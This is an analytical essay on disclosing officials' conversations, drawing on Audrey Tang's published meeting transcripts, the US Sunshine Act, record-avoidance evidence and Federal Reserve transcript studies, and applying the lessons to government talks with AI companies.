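### Uber asks for advice

On 10 April 2019 three representatives of Uber, the ride-hailing company, met Tang about the transport ministry's proposal to set a one-hour minimum for car rentals. Uber worked largely with rental cars in Taiwan, and Uber's Amit Jain said that 95% of its trips were shorter than an hour. Its drivers could become "e-taxi" drivers instead, but e-taxis could not charge less than the metered fare, and the government capped the number of taxis.

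SayIt's *2019-04-10 Meeting with Amit Jain* (2019) shows what each side wanted and where each made concessions. Tang said there was enough room under the cap for all of Uber's rental drivers. Uber's Renne Chou replied that it was "pretty close to the cap", and Tang later agreed that there was little room to grow. Tang also conceded that the ministry's explanation of another clause was ambiguous, and Chou asked for written clarification. When Jain asked for freedom to offer discounts at quiet times, Tang asked for figures and said the e-taxi regulation was easier to change.

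Chou also said that Uber's local taxi partners would not ask city governments for a trial of flexible pricing because they would face too much pressure from the rest of the industry. Tang wondered whether they were too weak to resist it, and Chou replied, "The fact that we are here today is evidence enough".

A meeting register would have shown only that Uber discussed transport rules with a minister. A rival taxi firm could learn from the transcript that Uber wanted to charge less than the metered fare and that Tang had not ruled it out, and could prepare a reply. But the public consultation closed two weeks after the meeting, so ten days of editing the transcript would have left the firm only a few days to respond.

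Uber's account of an earlier meeting with Tang, apparently the one with its adviser David Plouffe, is much less informative. Uber described "a good discussion" in which the two sides "differed on the details" of the taxi scheme, but did not say which details. One, as Tang recalls in the 2019 transcript, was Plouffe's complaint that the exam for a professional driving licence was rather hard.

Other transcripts include details that officials elsewhere would probably leave out of a readout. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Martina Larkin*, apparently from 2023, Larkin, the head of a technology non-profit, invites Tang, a serving minister, to join its advisory board. The invitation may have been proper, but a citizen checking for a conflict of interest can read her exact words.

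Transcripts also have gaps. When Tang met Microsoft in November 2020, she began by saying that she had read the company's briefing and wanted to go "straight to the point" (SayIt, 2020). She added that she had already gone over the plans with Microsoft's Taiwanese staff, who would visit her later that day to discuss the same meeting. An AI company could likewise put its real requests in a document and mention them only vaguely in the recorded conversation. A disclosure law would have to cover papers that the speakers rely on, as the US advisory committee law already does.

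### One minister's choice

Tang's rule applied only to people who accepted it. A lobbyist who didn't want a transcript could see another minister, and Uber was also dealing with the transport ministry and several city governments, which had more power over its business than Tang did. Nobody seems to have counted the people who declined to meet her on these terms. That count would be good evidence of how a compulsory rule might work, since such a rule would have to bind the people who refused.

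The right to edit is another weakness. In 2017, Tang told the journalist Kenton Chance that it let participants fix "typos, or whatever", which is vague. The Uber transcript does not show whether anyone changed it. Participants may well have only corrected mistakes and removed private details. But if a chief executive could delete a warning about a model before publication, the transcript would be misleading, especially because readers would assume it was complete. A law could allow corrections but require the original recording to be archived.

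Tang told Chance that she was barred "by my own volition" from national security discussions and confidential material. If she had access to state secrets, the law would require a security review of everything she published, which she did not want. Ten of the 32 ministries invited to send an official to her office had not done so, including the defence ministry.

A president or the head of an intelligence agency cannot do this. The head of a frontier AI company can't easily do it either, now that governments buy and restrict the company's models for security reasons. Tang's example is therefore of very little help in working out how to separate secrets from the rest of a conversation, which is the hardest part of applying disclosure to AI. By 2023 she was also head of national cybersecurity, a job that must have involved secrets. She was still publishing transcripts, but it is unclear how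 she reconciled the two.

The practice continued when Tang moved in 2022 from a cabinet post without a ministry to head the new Ministry of Digital Affairs, where she said that ministerial meetings and visits from lobbyists and journalists were published as transcripts or video. No law required her successors to continue it after she left in 2024, and there is little sign that they adopted it as a general rule. The archive used to be on a government web address, but Tang now maintains it with Bestian Tang on a separate site, so public access to the records depends partly on her choosing to keep them online.

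Nobody appears to have measured the effects either. Tang said that civil servants proposed bolder ideas because the transcript gave them credit, that readers emailed to correct her when she misquoted a regulation, and that visitors argued in terms of the public good. The second claim is easy to believe and quite important, since a mistake is hard to correct if nobody outside the room hears about it. Testing the others would require a comparison with similar meetings that Tang did not publish. She probably also attracted officials and visitors who already liked openness.

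### What the Sunshine Act requires

Congress passed the Sunshine Act after Watergate with almost no opposition. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, describes the law in *Government in the Sunshine Act*. The law applies to agencies run by a board or commission if the president appoints most of the members with the Senate's consent. About 50 agencies meet this definition, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

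The Act does not cover the White House or agencies with a single head. The Commerce Department has one secretary, so its export controls on Anthropic never required a meeting as the Act defines it. If the members of the FTC met to decide whether to investigate an AI company, the Act would apply, though they could probably close the meeting to the public.

A board must normally announce a meeting a week ahead and let the public watch, though not take part. Under the Act, a gathering counts as a meeting only if enough members attend to make a decision for the agency and they deliberate on its business. Three of the FCC's five commissioners therefore can't discuss a pending rule in private, but two can. One commissioner can also talk privately to any number of company executives.

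Courts have narrowed the definition further. In *FCC v. ITT World Communications* (1984), the Supreme Court held that members who gather to receive information are not holding a meeting, and that the Act did not cover consultations with foreign regulators. An appeals court later accepted a test under which a discussion counts as a meeting only if members consider specific proposals closely enough to form "reasonably firm positions". Under that test, a session at which an AI company briefed commissioners on its new model would probably not count, but a discussion among the commissioners about whether to restrict the model would.

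The Act has ten exemptions. All of them are optional, so a board may open a meeting that it could lawfully close.

| A board may close a meeting that would reveal or concern | Possible use in talks about AI |
|---|---|
| 1. Properly classified defence or foreign policy secrets | Foreign attempts to steal a model |
| 2. Internal personnel rules | Little |
| 3. Information that another statute protects | Warnings that companies share about cyber threats |
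| 4. Trade secrets and confidential business information | Training methods and customer lists |
| 5. Accusations of crime, or formal censure of a person | Whether a company broke the law |
| 6. Private personal information | An employee's complaint |
| 7. Law enforcement records | An open investigation |
| 8. Reports on the condition of banks | Little |
| 9. Information that would set off financial speculation, endanger a bank or seriously frustrate a planned action | An order against a company that sells shares |
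| 10. Lawsuits, subpoenas and formal rulings on individual cases | Whether to sue a developer |

The list resembles the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, but it lacks that act's exemption for internal advice. Congress wanted the public to see the deliberation, at least among the members. Exemption 9 also applies under the advisory committee law, but in 1989 a federal judge refused to let an advisory commission use the second half of it to close meetings for the sake of candid discussion.

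To close a meeting, a majority of all the members must vote for it on the record, and the agency's chief lawyer must certify that an exemption applies. The agency must then keep a complete transcript or recording of the closed meeting for at least two years, although detailed minutes are enough under exemptions 8 and 10 and the financial part of exemption 9. It must promptly release whatever is not exempt. The Act does not require a transcript of an open meeting, so a closed meeting may leave a better record. An AI disclosure law could usefully copy this arrangement, because it makes officials record in full the conversations they most want to keep private.

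Enforcement of the Sunshine Act is weak. A court can order an agency to release a transcript or to stop breaking the law, but according to ACUS, no court has reversed an agency's decision because of a violation of the Act.

### What the agencies did next

Most meetings under the Act were not fully open. *Information Disclosure* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, counted 704 meetings at 12 agencies in 1986. Of these, 227 were fully open, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission held 109 of those. At the other 11 agencies, about a fifth of the meetings were fully open. The Export-Import Bank closed all 80 of its meetings, and the FTC closed 38 of 40.

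The agencies mostly followed the law in doing this. The auditors examined the files of 47 closed or partly closed meetings and found the required vote in 46. They also listened to the tapes or read the minutes of 24, and in 21 the discussion fitted the exemption the agency had claimed. They couldn't check the other three because two tapes had interruptions and one set of minutes was missing. The sample was too small to generalize to the whole government, but it suggests that broad exemptions kept the public out more than lawbreaking did.

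ACUS was more worried about the meetings that no longer took place. Its *Improvements in the Administration of the Government in the Sunshine Act* (1984) found that members had become reluctant to discuss important matters together. In some agencies they had turned to one-to-one talks, memos, written votes and messages through staff. Congress had expected members to get used to openness, but ACUS concluded that they had not. It admitted that there was no accepted way to measure whether decisions had become worse. The finding about reluctance appears to rest largely on what people in and around the agencies said about their own habits.

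The best-documented change is notational voting, in which staff circulate a proposal and each member votes on paper without a meeting. An appeals court approved the procedure in 1978. Of the 32 agencies that researchers surveyed for a 2014 recommendation by ACUS, 14 said they settled more than three-quarters of their business this way. That figure includes routine matters that hardly need discussion, and it does not show how often the same agencies voted on paper before the Act took effect in 1977. Agency officials also told the researchers that they could generally work under the law.

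The use of staff as go-betweens was most noticeable at the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which decides disputes over workplace safety penalties. It has three members, so any two make a quorum. A former deputy general counsel of the commission, who worked there before and after the Act, wrote for the Cato Institute that commissioners could no longer telephone each other about a draft opinion and sent their lawyers to talk instead. The Act left the commissioners, whom the president had appointed for their expertise, with only a minor part in the discussion.

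This is one insider's opinion, but people at larger agencies reported much the same. InternetNews' *The toxic effect of the Sunshine Act* quotes a statement in which commissioners, probably from the FCC, complained that they had to rely on "written communications, staff, or one-on-one meetings". They thought some of their decisions were less well informed as a result. According to The Race to the Bottom's *Required Reading for New Commissioners (Part 1)*, SEC Commissioner Luis Aguilar noted that discussion often fell to staff. All of these people wanted more freedom to talk in private, so their accounts call for some caution.

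One former FCC official disagreed in a piece for Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns on communications policy. He recalled that when he joined in 1979, after the Act took effect, the commission met almost every week and sometimes twice. By the time he wrote, people spoke of "the monthly FCC meeting". The Act had not changed in between, so it cannot be the whole explanation for the decline. He partly credited the frequent early meetings to a chairman who loved debate.

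It is uncertain whether the Act reduced the total number of meetings, because the auditors' count covers a single year and no reliable count from before the Act seems to exist. The evidence is stronger for the shift to staff and written votes, because many people in different agencies described it and the quorum rule gave them an obvious reason to do it.

Reformers have proposed allowing private meetings on certain conditions. In 1995 a committee convened by ACUS suggested a trial in which members could meet in private if they published a detailed summary within five days. In return, they would stop using written votes for important matters and discuss those in public. ACUS closed soon afterwards for lack of funds, and the full body never voted on the idea. Next TV's *Eshoo Reintroduces FCC Collaboration Bill* (2015) describes a bill that would have let more than two FCC commissioners meet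 in private if both parties took part, no outsiders were present and they made no decision. The bill did not become law.

Press organisations opposed loosening the Act. They accepted that commissioners were reluctant to talk in public but said commissioners should change their behaviour. The former deputy general counsel called this a demand that human nature change. His objection is a good one for commissions that act like courts, since appeal judges also settle their opinions in private. It is weaker for a commissioner's talks with a company, which the Act leaves private anyway.

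The main lesson for AI is that officials will adapt to a precise definition of a meeting. The use of go-betweens at these agencies is a good reason for an AI law to cover aides. But such a law would produce far more transcripts, and it would still miss a go-between whom neither side employed.

### Empty archives

Openness may also discourage people from writing things down. This is a different kind of displacement, because the same people may hold the discussion in the same room but leave no record. Swedes call the result "empty archives".

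Sweden has given the public a right to see official documents since 1766. Critics there say officials have learned to telephone instead of writing, and to put little in the files. The law makes this fairly easy, since private notes and drafts generally don't become official documents unless someone files them. Government ministers also have much of their discussion at preparatory meetings and lunches, while the minutes of their formal weekly meeting mainly list decisions.

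That is plausible, but the Swedish case can't really test it. The right is so old that nobody can compare records from before and after it, and cabinets in countries with much weaker access laws also talk over lunch without minutes. The debate has relied heavily on anecdotes and on complaints from people who couldn't find a document they were looking for. A document might be missing because an official feared publicity or was just busy.

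Britain offers a better test because its Freedom of Information Act took effect in January 2005. For *The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government in the UK* (2010), Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover of University College London interviewed officials, surveyed people who had requested information and examined press coverage. They found little evidence that the law had made officials write less. A few interviewees gave examples, but many said that having no record of a decision was riskier for them than having to release one. A companion study of English local government reached a broadly similar conclusion, with some exceptions in politically sensitive cases.

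Senior politicians and civil servants strongly disagreed. Tony Blair, whose government passed the law, called himself a "nincompoop" for doing so, and Gus O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, told Members of Parliament that it had harmed frank discussion. The House of Commons Justice Committee heard these claims when it reviewed the law in 2012, but could not conclude with any certainty that a chilling effect existed.

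Interviews are a poor way to find out whether the law made officials write less down. Officials who avoid writing things down have a reason to deny it, and those who want a weaker law have a reason to exaggerate. Comparing records from before and after the law is also difficult, because other things were changing. The Butler review of intelligence on Iraq criticised Blair's informal style of government in July 2004, six months before anyone could use the new law, and email was replacing formal memos in the same years.

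*In Search of the Chill* (2003), by the archivists Kerry Badgley, Margaret Dixon and Paulette Dozois, took a more direct approach by comparing Canadian government files from before and after the country's access law of 1983. It found little sign that the law itself had changed what officials recorded. This is better evidence than recollection, but old files don't show which memos officials decided not to write, and few of the most sensitive files would have been easy to compare.

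### Messages that disappear

The clearest evidence of evasion comes from messaging apps. The UK's public inquiry into COVID-19 obtained a 2020 group chat among Scottish government officials in which a senior civil servant, Ken Thomson, reminded colleagues that the chat was "discoverable under FOI" and told them to know where the "clear chat" button was. An adviser joked that deleting WhatsApp messages was a bedtime ritual. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, had also deleted her messages, though she said she had not used the app for decisions and that anything important was in the official record. The Scottish government later decided to stop its staff using WhatsApp for official business.

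Thomson's message is unusually good evidence because he named the disclosure law as his reason. In most cases the motive is unclear, because people also set messages to disappear to guard against hackers or to save space on a phone. Von der Leyen's texts to Pfizer's chief executive seem to have been lost at least partly because she changed phones.

Officials had moved to private channels before such apps became popular. In 2011 the *Financial Times* reported that Michael Gove, then Britain's education secretary, and his advisers had used private email for government business. The Information Commissioner ruled the next year that the law still covered those messages. The ruling helped only requesters who already knew that the messages existed.

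Nobody knows how often officials avoid leaving records. The known cases came to light because an inquiry with legal powers demanded the messages or because someone leaked them, so they are neither a random sample nor a complete list. They do show that some officials who expect disclosure will choose a channel that leaves no record. The studies in Britain and Canada suggest that a right of access does little harm to most ordinary record-keeping, but both concern documents that the public might one day request. A law requiring publication of every conversation between a president and an AI company would give both of them a much stronger reason to avoid the record, and there seem to be no studies of that situation.

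## How officials speak when transcripts will be published

The best evidence on how people talk when they know others will read their words comes from the US Federal Reserve. In 1993 most members of its interest-rate committee were surprised to learn that there was a full record of their private meetings, which the public would soon be able to read. The Fed has transcripts from before and after this change, with many of the same people speaking. Tang's visitors, by contrast, had agreed to transcripts in advance, and most agencies under the Sunshine Act have no comparable record of how their members talked before the law.

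When people know that others will see what they say and do, they may prepare and behave better (the discipline effect), but they may also hold back dissent or untested ideas (the conformity effect). Researchers have searched these transcripts for both effects and found evidence of each at the Fed, though they agree much less about which was larger.

### The tapes that left a copy

The Federal Open Market Committee has 19 seats. Seven are for governors in Washington, whom the US president nominates, and 12 are for the presidents of regional Federal Reserve banks. The committee meets about eight times a year. Everyone speaks, but only 12 vote at any one time.

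Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) report in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* that staff taped the meetings from the mid-1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed the tapes were then erased. Staff did record over them, but only after typing up a nearly verbatim transcript, and a copy went into an archive that most members didn't know about.

In 1993 Henry Gonzalez, a congressman angry about the Fed's secrecy and about leaks to the markets, pressed it to become more open. Most of the Fed's policymakers learned that it had kept transcripts of past meetings around the time of a conference call on 15 October. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, was at first evasive with the House Banking Committee. The Fed then quickly agreed to release the existing transcripts once they were five years old. It did not formally extend the policy to future meetings until February 1995,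 but policymakers had good reason to expect this from November 1993.

Greenspan had warned Congress against publishing the transcripts. He said members tested new ideas on each other and rejected many, which they could not do if their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" would soon be public. He feared the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017) quotes another of his warnings, that publication could make the meetings "nearly unproductive".

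This is a good but imperfect natural experiment. The committee did not choose the change and few members saw it coming, but four had found out about the transcripts earlier in 1993. President Bill Clinton also appointed several academic economists to the board in the following years, while the economy was changing. After 1993 the Fed began lightly editing speakers' words for readability, which may have removed some short interruptions from the record.

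The transcripts also show that committee members disagreed more often than their votes suggested. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, read what members said before they voted and found that they disagreed with Greenspan's interest-rate proposal about 30% of the time, although only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. (A study of the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s found a similar gap, with dissents in 9% of official decisions and 40% of private votes.) The discussion can also reveal why members disagreed, which the votes don't show. According to the University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), what looks like a greater tolerance for inflation is often a different belief about how many jobs would be lost by reducing it.

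### Why an audience might make people work harder

The usual theory of the discipline effect comes from the economist Bengt Holmström. In his model, outsiders can't see someone's ability or effort, so they judge ability from results, which also depend on luck. Someone who slacks will therefore look less able than they are, and may miss out on a promotion or a better job later. Outsiders expect everyone to work hard for this reason, so hard work doesn't mislead them about ability, but people still have to work hard to avoid looking less able.

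The person works up to the point where a little more effort costs as much as it gains in future reputation:

g′(a) = Σ βˢ · hε / (h + s·hε), summed over s = 1, 2, 3 and so on

Here a is effort and g(a) is the burden of that effort on the person. The burden added by a little more effort, g′(a), is larger for someone who is already working hard. The number s counts future periods, and β, which is between 0 and 1, is how much the person cares about the next period compared with this one. h is the precision of what outsiders already know about the person's ability, and it grows over a career. hε is the precision of what outsiders see of the person's performance in each period. A transcript increases hε because it shows who said what, not only what the committee decided.

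Suppose only three future periods count, β is 0.9, and publication raises hε from 0.5 to 2. For a newcomer with h = 1, the three terms are about 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15 before publication and 0.60, 0.32 and 0.21 after. The table compares the sums with those for a veteran.

| | Before publication (hε = 0.5) | After publication (hε = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer (h = 1) | 0.65 | 1.13 |
| Veteran (h = 10) | 0.11 | 0.36 |

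If the cost of effort is a²/2, then g′(a) = a, so the figures in the table are the amounts of effort. Publication raises effort by about 0.48 for the newcomer and 0.25 for the veteran. The veteran's effort more than triples but remains well below the newcomer's level before publication.

Researchers have tested this prediction of the theory by checking whether newcomers changed more than veterans when the transcripts became public. The prediction fails when outsiders know almost nothing about someone (h close to 0). Each term is then close to βˢ/s whatever the value of hε, because outsiders will draw strong conclusions even from a blurred view, so publication would hardly change that person's effort.

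### Why it might make them agree

Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) explains how an audience can also make experts less useful. Showing outsiders the results of an expert's decision encourages the expert to use everything they know, but showing outsiders the decision itself can encourage the expert to ignore that knowledge and do what outsiders expect from an able person.

In an invented example, an adviser has to tell the government whether a new AI model is safe to release. Everyone knows that 80% of such models are safe. Half of all advisers are able and always judge correctly, and the other half are right 70% of the time. No adviser knows which kind they are. This adviser's own evidence points to danger, which raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 59%. The adviser should therefore warn the government.

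If outsiders see only the advice, a warning hurts the adviser's reputation. Most models are safe, so able advisers seldom warn, while less able advisers often warn by mistake. Outsiders who assume that advisers report honestly will therefore put the chance that an adviser is able at 34% after a warning and 56% after an approval. An adviser who cares mainly about reputation will approve even a model that seems unsafe. If outsiders instead see only whether the advice proved correct, they will raise their estimate to nearly 60% after correct advice and lower it to zero after incorrect advice. The same adviser then does best by being right, and will warn when a model seems unsafe.

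Conformity also makes it harder to choose good experts, because outsiders learn nothing about which ones are competent if everyone approves. This was a real danger for the Fed because inflation and unemployment figures were already public, so the transcripts mostly added information about what each member had said.

In other models, people who know how good they are may take unusual positions to show confidence, and in some of these models publicity makes committee members more contrarian. But newcomers are usually less sure of their ability, which makes them more likely to conform. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, said that a "young, career-oriented President who's got a family to feed" tends to oppose the governors more moderately.

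### New and experienced members compared

Hansen and colleagues ran the fullest test of both effects. They collected the transcripts of all 149 regular meetings under Greenspan, from 1987 to 2006, and focused on the four years on either side of November 1993 and on the 19 people who were members at the time of the change.

Each meeting had two main discussions. In the first, members gave views of the economy that they had usually spent weeks preparing, and Greenspan said fairly little. In the second, he opened with the interest rate he wanted, and the others had to respond on the spot. So discipline should show up mostly in the first discussion and conformity in the second.

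To measure what people talked about, the economists used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, without being given a list of subjects. Each group, or "topic", is a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and the method estimates how much of each statement belongs to each topic. The word "growth" can therefore count towards a topic about the economy in one place and a topic about wages in another. The economists set the number of topics at 40. They then used Meade's record of who had disagreed with Greenspan to pick out the topics that helped to predict disagreement, 12 for the first discussion and 10 for the second.

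On average, the meetings became more scripted. In the policy discussion, the typical member spoke 30% more words after the change but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members also used 53% more numbers in the economic discussion and 45% more in the policy discussion.

These averages could reflect the economy, the Fed's editing or a general fashion for technical language. So the economists compared members with different amounts of experience at the Fed, controlling for each person's usual habits and for anything that affected a whole meeting. The table shows how the gap between a newer member and a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed changed after November 1993, as a percentage of the average before that date. An asterisk marks a result that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

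| Newer members, compared with veterans | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Separate statements | −6% | −34%* |
| Questions | −3% | −52%* |
| Numbers used | +48%* | +78%* |
| Share of speech on data topics | +24%* | +6% |
| Concentration on a few topics | −5% | +9%* |
| Similarity to the committee's average topics (one of three measures) | −7%* | +6%* |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | not measured | +3.5%* |

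Newer members brought more data and more varied subjects to the economic discussion, which suggests that they had prepared harder. In the policy discussion, they spoke less often, asked fewer questions and stayed closer to the subjects others raised. The same people seem to have changed in both ways on the same day. The drop in questions matters most for conversation disclosure, because asking a question is often the only way to find out that an expert is wrong.

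To check these results, the economists pretended that the change had come in October 1990 and looked for the same pattern. They found almost no significant effects. However, the gap in the use of numbers in the economic discussion widened by about as much after the false date (48%) as after the real one, although the 48% estimate was too uncertain to count as significant. The extra numbers are therefore weaker evidence of discipline than the result for data topics, which went in the opposite direction after the false date.

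The dissent figure is also uncertain. The economists estimated it from the topics people discussed, rather than by counting disagreements. When they used Meade's count of actual disagreements, newer members again seemed to dissent less, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 70 topics instead of 40, the estimated effect was similar in size but no longer significant.

### Did discipline win?

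If newer members knew more but said less of what they thought, the committee could have ended up better or worse informed. Hansen and colleagues tried to find out which by measuring each member's influence. They adapted PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, which treats a page as important if other important pages link to it. In their version, a member counts as influential if colleagues, especially influential ones, later talk about the same topics.

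The economists measured influence within a meeting, from the economic discussion to the policy discussion, and from one meeting's policy discussion to the next. On both measures, newer members gained influence after 1993 compared with veterans. Their influence on the whole committee rose by 1% to 7%, depending on how the economists measured similarity. Their influence on Greenspan at the following meeting rose by 2% to 12%. The economists concluded that preparation added more information than conformity suppressed.

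That conclusion depends heavily on what "influence" means. A newer member who learned to talk about whatever Greenspan cared about would also seem influential at the next meeting, because Greenspan's interests probably did not change much in six weeks, so conformity itself would raise the score. The measure within a meeting is less open to this objection, since it starts from the economic discussion, where newer members had become less like their colleagues. On that measure, newer members gained influence on the committee, but their gain in influence on Greenspan was significant in only one of three versions, and only weakly. Discipline may well have outweighed conformity, but there is better evidence that both existed than about which was larger.

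Even a large gain in influence would not prove that interest rates were better. The economists say as much themselves.

### Dissent and argument

An earlier study, Meade and Stasavage's *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), reached a gloomier conclusion. It used Meade's record of what committee members said between 1989 and 1997, and found that they became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan once they knew others would read their words. Meade and Stasavage's 2004 working paper found this for both the interest rate and the committee's stated "bias", its signal about where rates might go next. Naked Capitalism's *Did FOMC Transparency Lead to Overly Low Interest Rates?* (2008) reproduces a column in which Meade and Stasavage suggested that openness may have allowed Greenspan's views to dominate American policy.

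They compared the committee before and after 1993 without separating new members from old ones. A committee may agree more in calm times, or when its chairman has recently been proved right. Greenspan's reputation rose during the 1990s, which could partly explain why members voiced less disagreement. Still, Meade's hand-coded record has an advantage over word counts because a person read what each member said and decided whether it was a disagreement.

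The political scientists John Woolley and Joseph Gardner tested whether members still gave reasons for their views by counting words that typically introduce a premise or a conclusion. After allowing for the state of the economy, the chairman and other influences, they found that publication had no effect on how often members used such words. Members used them more often when they disagreed more and when they shared the speaking time more equally. How often they did so also depended heavily on who was chairman.

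This counts against Greenspan's fear that the record would contain only bland statements. But members may have given as many reasons as before while doing less to test each other's, since a speech written the day before can contain plenty of reasons without answering anybody. Woolley and Gardner also noticed that fewer people spoke per 100 words of transcript in the years around the change, which fits the evidence of longer prepared statements. Ernest Patrikis, a senior New York Fed official who left in 1998, remembered lively debate turning into scripted performance.

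### A newer and more favourable estimate

In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (January 2026), Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello tried to estimate whether members' advice had improved. They studied 5,570 interest-rate recommendations made by 102 members at 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008.

They confirmed that disagreement fell. Before the change, governors differed from the chairman by at least a quarter of a percentage point 29% of the time. Afterwards, the figure was about ten percentage points lower, allowing for the state of the economy. It fell by much less for the regional presidents.

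To judge whether this was harmful, they built a model in which each member has some private information about the economy, a personal leaning towards higher or lower rates, and a wish to look like an unbiased expert. Someone who always argues for low rates doesn't look like an expert, because rates sometimes ought to rise, so they have a reason to moderate their advice when the public can read it. The economists call this mimicking. It reduces disagreement by weakening people's biases, so the drop in dissent that worried Meade and Stasavage could be partly an improvement.

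In their estimates, the benefit of mimicking outweighed the harm from conformity and other ways of playing to an audience. Publication made correct recommendations more likely overall, if mistakes in booms and recessions are considered equally bad. It helped in recessions but did some harm in booms, so someone who worried mainly about inflation might still prefer secrecy.

However, nobody observed which recommendations were correct, so the model estimates this from economic forecasts and the pattern of members' recommendations. It also treats every recommendation as a choice between a higher and a lower rate, and leaves out any extra preparation. It predicts about 70% of individual recommendations correctly, which is respectable but leaves much unexplained.

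Two of its findings don't fit well with the earlier work. The typical governor in the model cares more about reputation than the typical regional president, whereas Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects when they left the governors out. Both studies conclude that openness helped on balance, but one attributes this to preparation and the other to moderation, so they support each other less than their similar conclusions suggest.

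The study also found that regional presidents paid more attention to local conditions once the public could read their words. When district unemployment rose from well below the national average to well above it, the typical president went from wanting an interest rate 0.14 percentage points above the one the committee adopted to wanting one 0.14 points below it. It found no such clear pattern under secrecy. Publication seems to have made the presidents think more about readers at home, who may want something different from the rest of the country.

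### Advisers in a laboratory

Nobody can see what a Fed governor privately believes, but experimenters can choose what information participants get and watch what they do with it. Fehrler and Hughes did this with 132 students in Zurich for *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (2015).

In each round, two students acted as a committee and a third as an observer. The computer chose a red or a blue jar with equal probability, and the committee voted on which it was. A quarter of committee members were well informed and learned the right colour. The rest saw a single ball that matched the jar only 55% of the time. Members could exchange messages before voting. The committee chose red only if both members voted for it, so blue was the status quo.

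Committee members' pay depended on how likely an observer thought it was that they were well informed, and they earned nothing for a correct decision. In one version, the observer saw only the group's decision and the right answer. In a second, the observer also saw the individual votes, and in a third, the votes and all the messages.

| What the observer saw | Wrong decisions when blue was right | Wrong decisions when red was right | All wrong decisions |
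|---|---|---|---|
| Only the decision | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| Decision and votes | 16% | 46% | 31% |
| Decision, votes and messages | 16% | 51% | 33% |

The main reason was that people hid their ignorance. In private, more than 90% told their partner how well informed they were, and almost all were honest. When the observer could read the chat, only about half said how well informed they were. Four-fifths of those claimed to be well informed, and about half of these claims were false. Partners could no longer tell whose information to trust. Some people also stuck to their first opinion when they had good reason to change it, because well-informed people never needed to change theirs.

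Publicity did reduce mistakes when blue was right, because members who would not give way rarely reached the unanimous vote needed for red. Someone who greatly feared a wrong change to the status quo would have done better with an open committee. A government deciding whether to lift a restriction on a dangerous model might be in that position.

The version with public votes and private messages did nearly as badly as full publicity. In theory it should have worked as well as secrecy, but well-informed members sometimes lied to their partners about the colour so that they alone would vote correctly. This version resembles a committee that settles matters privately and then votes in public. Greenspan had predicted that publication would lead to this, with members talking one-to-one beforehand and using meetings merely to announce "already agreed-upon positions".

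It is hard to know how much that happened at the Fed. Laurence Meyer, who joined the board in 1996, wrote that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain what he wanted to do. This may have been an old habit. The regional presidents worked in other cities and had fewer chances to talk privately, yet newer presidents changed their behaviour at least as clearly as the committee as a whole, so private talks with governors can't account for the whole effect.

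The experiment could not have found a discipline effect, because the students were given their information and could not work to get more. The observer also read the messages immediately, not five years later, and the students had no professional duty to get the answer right. The experiment is good evidence that an audience makes people conceal what they don't know, but it can't show whether openness is harmful on balance.

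### From interest rates to AI

Most of the Fed committee's unusual features made the discipline effect more likely. It met on known dates with a fixed agenda, and staff sent out forecasts beforehand. The same people came back every six weeks or so and could see whether their colleagues had done the work. Conversations about AI between leaders and executives seldom happen this way. The White House lunch in September and the one at Évian brought together guests who had no regular meeting to prepare for, and a chief executive can call a president without notice. These conversations are much more like the Fed's policy discussion, where newer members asked fewer questions, than its economic discussion, where they brought more data.

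The Bank of England later based its own transcript policy on this difference. Its rate-setters usually debated freely on the first day of a meeting and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank agreed to publish transcripts of the second day after an eight-year delay and to keep the first day private. In *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes He Has*, Hays interviewed Meade about Kevin Warsh, the former Fed governor whose review for the Bank led to this policy. Meade expected Warsh to seek more open debate at the Fed too.

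A government could divide its talks with AI companies in the same way, by publishing formal briefings and keeping the discussion afterwards private. That would probably produce better briefings. But companies are most likely to ask for favours in the private discussion, and preventing favours is one of the main reasons to publish. Central bank policymakers were not trying to sell each other anything, so the Bank could keep its first day private with less risk.

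Most of the people an AI law would cover are famous. Holmström's model implies that presidents and well-known chief executives, like the veteran in the table, would add less effort than newcomers, because outsiders already know a good deal about these leaders. Their aides and less famous guests would add more. The model could be wrong about leaders, since voters may know a president very well without knowing whether the president understands AI. On that subject even a famous politician may be a newcomer, with a strong reason to prepare and an equally strong reason not to ask a basic question.

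The laboratory results make this second possibility worrying. A head of government who doesn't know what a safety test measures needs to say so before making a decision. If the transcript will be published before the next election, the leader may pretend to understand instead. With a delay as long as the Fed's, many leaders will have left office by the time of publication, which would weaken both the temptation to pretend and the incentive to prepare.

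Results are also harder to judge in AI policy than in monetary policy. Most economists can form a view within a few years about whether an interest rate was too high, though they still argue about it. If a government relaxes an AI rule and no disaster follows, it may have been right or merely lucky. Outsiders then have little to judge officials by except what they said, and Prat's model predicts the most conformity under those conditions. An adviser who warns about a rare disaster would look foolish in most years, even if the advice was sound.

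The biggest difference between the Fed's committee and conversations involving AI executives is commercial interest. Committee members share a legal mandate, and in these models they want outsiders to think they are competent. An executive's remarks would also be read by customers, investors and rivals. Mentioning a weakness in an AI model could lose the company a contract, even if it made the executive sound competent. Executives might also prepare more in order to make the company look good, and choose plenty of numbers for that purpose, which researchers counting words would record as discipline. Executives and officials are often bargaining as well, so an executive who keeps quiet may just be protecting a negotiating position.

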